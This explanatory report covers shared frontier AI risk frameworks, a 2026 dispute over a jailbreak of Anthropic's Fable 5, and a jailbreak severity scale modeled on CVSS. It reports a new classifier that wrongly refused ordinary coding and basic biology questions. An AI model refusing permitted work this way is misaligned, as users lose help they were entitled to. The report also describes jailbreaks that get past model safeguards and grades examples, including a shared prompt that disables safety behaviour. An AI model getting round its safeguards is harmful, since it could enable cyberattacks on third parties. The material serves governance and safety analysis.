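# Shared measurement frameworks for frontier AI risk, and how provisional ones become lasting standards

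## What a risk measurement framework is and who takes part

A risk measurement framework for frontier AI is an agreement on how to assess how dangerous a model is. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The parties agree on what to test, how to score it, which score calls for action and who checks the result. Since 2023, developers have written frameworks for their own models, and governments have started to write shared ones, which are mostly voluntary and often written in a hurry. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by what models can do, with no cut-off for computing power, so the set of models under a framework changes as the technology advances.

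### The four parts

For example, in the frontal crash test behind the US government's five-star car safety ratings, a car runs into a rigid barrier at 35 miles an hour with instrumented dummies in the front seats. The object measured is the force on the dummies' bodies. A scoring rule converts the readings into a chance of serious injury, and then into stars. No one has to act on the stars, but a separate federal standard limits the same kinds of reading, and a maker may not sell a model that exceeds those limits. Each limit is a threshold, and the ban on sale is the response. The verifier is the road safety agency, which gets its test cars from ordinary dealers so that makers can't send in specially built ones.

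AI developers' own policies have roughly the same structure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which includes OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons. Under these rules, OpenAI measures how much a model helps someone make such a weapon. A model scores "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help with a known threat than the tools available in 2021, and "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group does most of the checking.

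Two of these parts are much weaker than their equivalents in the crash test. Careful assessors could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help, and the verifier works for the company whose model it judges. Other policies have bigger gaps. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, all but those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, and found a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing in only seven. All twelve addressed accountability, but METR's category includes policies that only state an intention to set up oversight, which is well short of having a working verifier. Developers also disagree about how much to rely on numbers. xAI and Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the science is young and it wants room to adjust.

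### Capability, safeguards and the risk that remains

"How dangerous is this model?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from answering a different question from the one asked.

Capability is what a model can do. A capability evaluation tests this directly, usually with the model's safeguards off, for example by asking the model to break into a simulated company network. A safeguard is a measure that stops people from using a dangerous ability, such as a classifier, a program that screens requests and blocks the harmful ones. Testers assess safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its protections, and rank the ones they find on a severity scale by how much harm each could enable. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for both capability and safeguards. Risk here has its standard meaning in safety engineering,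 the probability of harm together with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international guide on writing safety standards.

A toy calculation shows how the three relate. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month to get a model's help with a break-in. Then:

successful attacks = attempts × share that gets past the safeguards × share in which the model's help is good enough

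Model A is very capable. Its help would be good enough for an attack to succeed in 40% of cases, but its safeguards stop 99% of attempts, so the expected number of successful attacks in 1,000 attempts is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 4. Model B is weak and has no safeguards. Every attempt gets through, but its help is good enough in only 0.4% of cases, so the expected number is also 4 (1,000 × 1 × 0.004). The two models have the same residual risk on this measure, even though a capability test alone would rank A as a hundred times as dangerous as B, and a safeguard test alone would show B letting through a hundred times as many attempts as A.

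They still differ in other ways, though. If someone publishes a jailbreak that gets half of all attempts past A's safeguards, A's figure jumps from 4 to 200, while B's stays the same. A thief who copies A's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could remove the safeguards altogether, which helps explain why eleven of the twelve policies METR compared cover the security of weights. The calculation also counts attacks without accounting for how bad each one is, and a more capable model may well enable worse ones. A framework that reports only residual risk doesn't show how much depends on the safeguards holding, so there's a case for publishing all three figures.

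Many developers pair each level of capability with a required strength of safeguard. Anthropic's policy, for example, pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". The pairing works only if someone has shown in advance that the safeguards are strong enough for the capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that step largely missing from one framework it assessed, in which a Safety Advisory Group (the name of OpenAI's internal panel) judges the level of risk. That framework linked capability thresholds to safeguard thresholds only as a guideline. The developer also defined acceptable risk partly by comparison with what other companies' models already allow, so the risk it tolerated could rise whenever a competitor became less careful.

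Somebody also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), describes how safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this. The developer documents every step taken to reduce a risk, and a named "risk owner" then either accepts what is left or pays for more work. The paper applies this to a model that has learned information relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from its training data. Training on human feedback teaches the model to refuse to share it, but imperfectly, so the developer adds a further layer of safety training. The risk owner may then accept a side effect of the feedback training, a greater tendency to flatter users. The risk owner for frontier AI is normally the developer, but much of the possible harm would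 fall on people outside the company, which is the basic reason to involve anyone else.

### What each party brings

Qiao and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to how much each party actually controls the models, what information it has access to and how able it is to respond. Under that rule, no party can run a framework alone.

Developers have the models, including versions without safeguards, and most of the test data, but they don't know what hostile states and criminal groups are planning. When Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the US government test their models before release, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies couldn't run national security tests on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

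Governments have the classified threat knowledge, and they can pass laws. The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025, when, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, the commerce secretary complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. It is still better known as CAISI, but its web page now uses a longer name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That wording is consistent with a September 2026 order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies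 were applying the order unevenly. CAISI's British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tested frontier models since 2023.

Secret knowledge helps only if it shapes the tests. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, said that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." A threat model is an account of who might do what harm, and by what route. Lynch wanted CAISI to publish what it tests for, but secrecy makes that harder. Many governments have little capacity to test at all. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026 and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability.

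Evaluators such as METR are independent of both the developer and the state, but their access depends on what the developer agrees to show them, and they can't order anyone to act on a finding. Developers can also hire external auditors, who may get deeper access but are somewhat less independent. Six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to hire such auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In a given framework, any of these parties could be the verifier, who checks the developer's measurements.

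The last group is industry bodies, chiefly the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Engineers from rival companies can compare methods there and agree on common ones. Ziosi and colleagues describe its publications, like UK AISI's, as specific technical guidance that is easy to update, which matters because a test can go out of date within months. The Forum has no authority over companies that aren't members.

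### Evaluations, frameworks, standards and regulation

An evaluation is a single test and its result, such as a model breaking into a simulated network in six runs out of ten. It becomes part of a framework once the parties have agreed what that result means, what follows from it and who confirms it.

A framework becomes a de facto standard when most parties follow it even though no standards body or law requires them to. Capability thresholds have arguably become one among the large developers, but only as a general idea, since each company still sets its own. A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts under published procedures. ISO has standards for managing AI risk, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that they mainly address narrow systems built for one purpose, and that there is not yet a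 stable scientific consensus on frontier models for a new standard to record. UK AISI is working at an earlier stage. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal standards, and states that the institute does not wish to impose requirements. CAISI is also drafting guidance, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on how to measure the extra ability that people gain from a model's help.

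Regulation is different because ignoring it is unlawful, but it doesn't have to set any numbers. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that includes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they meet the EU's AI Act, specifies a little more about the measurement itself. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

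The White House accord, which belongs in none of these categories, is a promise to have controls and audits, with the measurements still to come. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported no mechanism for enforcing it.

### When a framework counts as durable

A framework is durable if it is still in use after a change of government or company leadership, has users who did not write it, and is revised through a regular procedure. The US crash-test programme meets all three conditions. It has continued through changes of government since the late 1970s, carmakers and buyers rely on ratings they did not design, and the agency that runs it changes the tests through public notice and comment.

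Each condition rules out a different kind of failure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, number 14110, lasted less than fifteen months before the next president rescinded it on his first day in office, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders can use a framework only if they can read it. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had released neither the document nor the metrics. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the text still unpublished in September. Regular revision requires a custodian, a body that owns the text, updates it and settles disputes about its use. The custodian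 also needs some stability, but CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

An institution can survive even if its framework doesn't. CAISI has outlasted a change of president and two changes of name, but that doesn't show that any particular CAISI test or threshold has. International reporting has also continued. The governments at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of scientific reviews, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) continues. Those reviews summarise evidence and set no thresholds. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories of the September accord as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is too recent to judge by any of the three conditions.

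| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | |
| September 2023 | First developer publishes a frontier safety policy | METR |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit commissions an international scientific report | Bengio and colleagues |
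| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree in Seoul to publish safety policies | METR |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | MeriTalk |
| July 2025 | EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI | METR |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Singer and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report appears | Bengio and colleagues |
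| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary pre-release review | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 July 2026 | Commerce Department confirms that CAISI's director is leaving | Axios |
| 3 August 2026 | White House says its testing framework is final but withholds the text | Wang |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| 12 October 2026 | UK AISI sets out its plan for technical best practice | AI Security Institute |
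| 3 December 2026 | White House publishes the accord's first deadlines, for December and January | Stan |

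## How the Fable 5 dispute produced a shared framework in June and July 2026

In June 2026 two of the world's most capable models went offline because of a dispute over a single jailbreak. Within 18 days, several large companies had responded by starting to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks. Much of what is known comes from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic. They contradict each other about who said what, but the order of events is fairly clear.

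### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that divert risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

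Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

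Anthropic says that on the afternoon of 12 June the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the government did not explain. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

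Freifeld, who saw the letter for Reuters, reported that Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The severity of the jailbreak was not the legal ground. Officials already distrusted Anthropic on foreign access to its models. The Washington Post reported, according to Herrera and Nolan, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

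### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the flaws the model had found were few, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private firms had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent narrow jailbreaks altogether, and warned that recalling a model over one would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same rule to every developer.

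Anthropic published more evidence at the end of the month, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried eight other models on that task, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

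Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the result, but it also had outside support. It gave the Amazon research to Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They acknowledged that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but said they were not "uniquely good", as CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

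The government did not publish its own tests, so readers have to piece together its case from other sources. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the concern was that someone had bypassed the safeguards on an exceptionally capable model, and it hardly mattered that weaker models could find the same flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the argument better than the officials did: Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so if people could easily bypass them, Fable 5 could pose the same danger.

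Anthropic measured how much extra ability the jailbreak had demonstrably given someone and found none, while officials were worried about how much ability lay behind the safeguard. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround had opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's results are strong evidence that Amazon's researchers did not demonstrate this, but they can't show how far a determined attacker might have taken the same method. Neither side published a test of that.

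Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, and another told Politico that the controls had come only after officials begged the company for hours to cooperate. People close to Anthropic replied that it had received no details, had never refused to fix anything and had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A week later, President Trump seemed to side with the company. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) quotes him as saying that it had "behaved very responsibly".

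One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is right, a severity score alone would not have prevented the dispute. The two sides would also have needed to agree on how quickly a developer must respond while the severity is still uncertain.

### From impasse to settlement

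Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. On 18 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and jointly develop a framework for judging when future jailbreaks posed a serious danger. Judging the severity of each jailbreak was a more tractable problem than preventing all of them.

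Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick the same day. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter recorded a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained offline. The Pentagon and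 the NSA still had to approve its return, Axios reported in *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The settlement is described publicly in Lutnick's letter of 30 June and in Anthropic's post. The letter lists three broad commitments, which the law firm Spencer Fane sets out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The post gives more detail but leaves much open.

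| Commitment in the Commerce letter | What Anthropic's post adds | What the post leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | Quick investigation of significant jailbreaks; new safeguards shared with the government for independent testing | Which jailbreaks count as significant |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Early government access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | How early, and whether a bad result would stop a release |
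| Inform the government of malicious activity | Notice of misuse patterns; threat reports before publication | How soon Anthropic must give notice |

Anthropic also promised staff and computing power for joint research with the government. Separately, it announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and invited other developers to join.

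As the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover jailbreak attempts in general. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that the model had become worse at coding and was refusing basic biology questions.

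According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But in a US official's account in Axios, CAISI and the NSA told the company that its first changes weren't good enough. Both accounts can be true if the safeguards were strong overall but weak at the point Amazon had found. CAISI's own reasoning would help explain the difference, but officials had reportedly told it earlier in June to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

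Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for bringing them back and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Who was in the room

There were two negotiations. One was in Washington, where the government and Anthropic were deciding when the models could return. The government side included Lutnick's department with CAISI, the NSA, the national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, could go through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists. People familiar with the talks said Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared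 by U.S. for wider use*, 2026), but a source told Axios that he never stepped back.

A different group, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, was drafting the severity scale. The partners know a great deal about software security, but they were also customers who wanted Mythos back, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Amazon's position was especially odd because it had also invested in Anthropic and discovered the jailbreak that made people want a severity scale.

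OpenAI was the most obvious absentee. Axios reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, was also on hold at the government's request, but that the company was not privy to Anthropic's talks and was holding daily technical discussions of its own. The two companies were therefore working out terms with the government separately. Both were asking for a codified process in place of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios.

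Foreign governments were missing from the drafting too. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence needed to handle a shared crisis. Anthropic hoped that the scale, and its own work with the government, might be the start of a template for global coordination, but its post names no foreign institute, independent evaluator or standards body among the drafters. Spencer Fane notes that the businesses that lost access also had no say in the settlement.

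### What each side could threaten

The government could keep the models offline by letter, enforceable by criminal and civil penalties. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of models if they didn't follow the voluntary review path in Executive Order 14409.

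Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove argues in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the risk of the government switching off the company's products at any time could obstruct those plans. The company had gone to court over an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but this time it complied and negotiated.

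But the company had some leverage too. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the powers behind it were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. The government had not published the order or its legal basis, according to Just Security. A long shutdown would also have deprived American cyber defenders of a valuable tool and annoyed allies, who raised the need for cooperation on safety standards at that month's G7 summit. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos as well. Both sides had reasons to settle quickly, and promising to write standards later required little of either.

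### What the hurry did to the content

No one seems to have set a deadline for the severity scale. The pressure to finish it came from the shutdown, which cost Anthropic and its customers more each day. That pressure probably shaped the scale in several ways.

The settlement favoured what the parties could check within two weeks. Blocking one known technique has a clear measure of success, so the settlement gives a precise number for that but not for the general strength of the safeguards. Anthropic also accepted more false alarms to get the model back, and put off reducing them until the following weeks.

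Anthropic's post on 30 June only outlined the scale. It listed four criteria, covering what a jailbreak gives an attacker and how easily people could find and use it. Spencer Fane traces this design to the existing scoring system for software flaws. The post gave no weights for combining the criteria. Unlike a crash test, it also set no scores that would trigger action and did not settle who would do the scoring. It described an immediate response only for the most severe class of jailbreak.

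The outline also leaned towards Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, the question on which Anthropic had its best evidence. A jailbreak that only reproduced what Haiku 4.5 could do would score low on this criterion. The outline deals less well with the officials' worry about what else the same flaw might expose, though its criterion for breadth captures some of it. This may not have been deliberate, since people who draft a standard straight after a dispute naturally start from the arguments they have just been making.

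There is a case for working this way. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass was proud of the speed, and the dispute got rival companies to start work on a common scale, which the industry had not produced in calmer times. Leaving the numbers blank may also be better than rushing to set bad ones. Anthropic called the scale a work in progress and expected it to change as partners gave feedback. But if a similar jailbreak had turned up in early July, neither side would have had an agreed score to appeal to, and the outcome would again have depended on Lutnick's judgement.

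### Why there was no yardstick, and no home for one

Before June, according to Anthropic, developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. This was probably partly because a shared scale had been less urgent. Attackers gain little that is new from jailbreaking a model whose abilities are already widely available, and Anthropic first showed a Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026.

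Testing had also begun before there was any agreement on what the results should lead to. Anthropic had worked with the US government on pre-release tests for nearly two years. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, yet it forced the model offline three days after launch. Because there was no agreement on what counted as failing, passing the tests gave the company little protection.

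The administration opposed formal rules while intervening case by case, which made such an agreement less likely. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called this approach a "shadow AI policy". Executive Order 14409 was ten days old at the time of the shutdown, and its classified benchmarks were not due until August. Those benchmarks were meant to identify highly capable models and would not have settled how to rank a jailbreak of one. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some frontier models might warrant export restrictions, but he told CyberScoop that such decisions needed clear rules and consistent standards.

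In mid-July Spencer Fane wrote that there was "no clear regulatory home" for AI governance, and called for a durable rulemaking process based on statute. CAISI already existed, in the same department that had imposed the controls, and Kessler pointed to it when members of Congress asked who had assessed the models. But the June order had divided responsibility for testing among several security agencies, including the NSA, and had not given CAISI the central role. Although CAISI had the staff to test a classifier at short notice, nobody had made it responsible for maintaining a common scale.

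## How the severity of a jailbreak is scored

Developers rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to get rid of them. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Anthropic published a draft severity scale in early July, just after the dispute over Fable 5, and the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November. Both are modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software.

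### The four axes

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help people attack computers. A jailbreak that unlocked help with a biological weapon would need a different scale.

Getting past a safeguard on Anthropic's Fable 5 isn't always dangerous, because the model's classifiers block some low-risk work as well as dangerous requests. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. For now they also block high-risk work such as penetration testing, in which professionals break into a client's systems to find weaknesses, because they can't distinguish professionals from criminals. Anthropic would like to allow much of the low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but blocks a large share of it as a "safety margin" to make it less likely that something worse gets through. Some jailbreaks unlock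 only this low-risk work, but a simple count of successful bypasses would give them the same weight as one that produced working ransomware.

The CJS scale rates each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

| Axis | What raters ask | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
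| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 0: no further | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | 0: a single software flaw | Many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
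| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Discoverability also has a middle level for techniques that testers would find with standard effort, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026).

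Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain is about skill in attacking computers, and raters ask whether the output would speed up an expert or only help a novice. Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. A jailbreak that took weeks of skilled prompting but produced work useful to a professional hacker would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

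Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain. Suppose the jailbroken model reports twenty flaws and only two are real. The attacker then needs an expert to pick out the two, and expert judgement is what the jailbreak was supposed to provide.

### From four scores to one level

Raters add up the four scores, and the total places the jailbreak in one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

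Anthropic intends the bands to be exponential, with each one "several times" more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1 (4 × 4 × 4). This is probably because the possible harms range from a nuisance to a national emergency, and a scale with equal steps would put most of that range in its top band. Because the scale is exponential, a team shouldn't average levels or assume that fixing four CJS-1 jailbreaks makes up for leaving one CJS-4 open.

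Adding the scores can make sense on a scale like this. If the expected harm is roughly the product of how much a jailbreak helps each attacker, how many tasks it works on and how many people can use it, then the logarithm of the harm is the sum of the logarithms of those factors. This only works if the axis scores behave like logarithms, and Anthropic claims only that the scale is logarithmic "in spirit". The zero rule also fits this reading, because the product is zero when a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, while the sum of the other three scores could still be large.

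Raters may raise the calculated level if they think the rubric understates the danger, but they may never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output bad enough to need a response on its own, a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that is much worse in combination with other unfixed ones. The draft doesn't specify who decides whether to raise the level, which matters because a government and a developer could agree on all four scores and still disagree about the final level.

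Anthropic's examples range from help with a basic database attack that common tutorials already explain, at the bottom of the scale (CJS-0), to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, at the top (CJS-4).

The levels are supposed to guide the response. For the most severe class, Anthropic had promised in June to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity, and it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class was a jailbreak that someone was already using to devastate power grids or banks. But none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak, and the shared prompt in the July draft reaches CJS-4 without any such attack. Anthropic would need to resolve this mismatch before another company could adopt the same response.

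### The same jailbreak at two dates

In its main worked example, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak would have given attackers a new capability and counted as more severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak today would provide no capability gain and be scored CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

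Some invented scores show how the arithmetic works. Suppose raters in December 2021 give the jailbreak 4 for capability gain, 2 for ease of weaponization, 0 for breadth because it finds only this one flaw, and 0 for discoverability because only a trusted reporter knows about it, for a total of 6. As other tools catch up, the capability gain score falls to 3, then 2, then 1, and the total falls to 5, then 4, then 3. When the capability gain score reaches 0, the other scores add to 2, but the zero rule overrides them and the result is CJS-0.

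If the reporter in the December 2021 case published the technique and nothing else changed, the discoverability score would jump from 0 to full marks. The total would rise, and the level might rise with it, although the model would be no more capable. This could create an awkward incentive if a developer paid researchers by CJS level, because someone who kept a jailbreak confidential would earn less than its severity after publication would justify.

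The example also shows why raters need some discretion. A score of 0 for breadth lowers the total, yet a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before anyone could defend against it would have been extremely dangerous. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this case because it includes new, hard-to-find critical flaws in widely used software.

### How CVSS turns judgements into a number

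CVSS rates a software flaw from 0.0 to 10.0, whether a person or a model found it. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

In version 3.1, a rater answers eight multiple-choice questions. Three are about impact: how badly would an attack damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system's data and services? Four are about how hard the attack is, and the last is whether it can spread beyond the component that contains the flaw (a change of "scope"). Seven of the answers have a fixed weight. When the scope doesn't change, the weights are:

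| Question | Possible answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each rated separately | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

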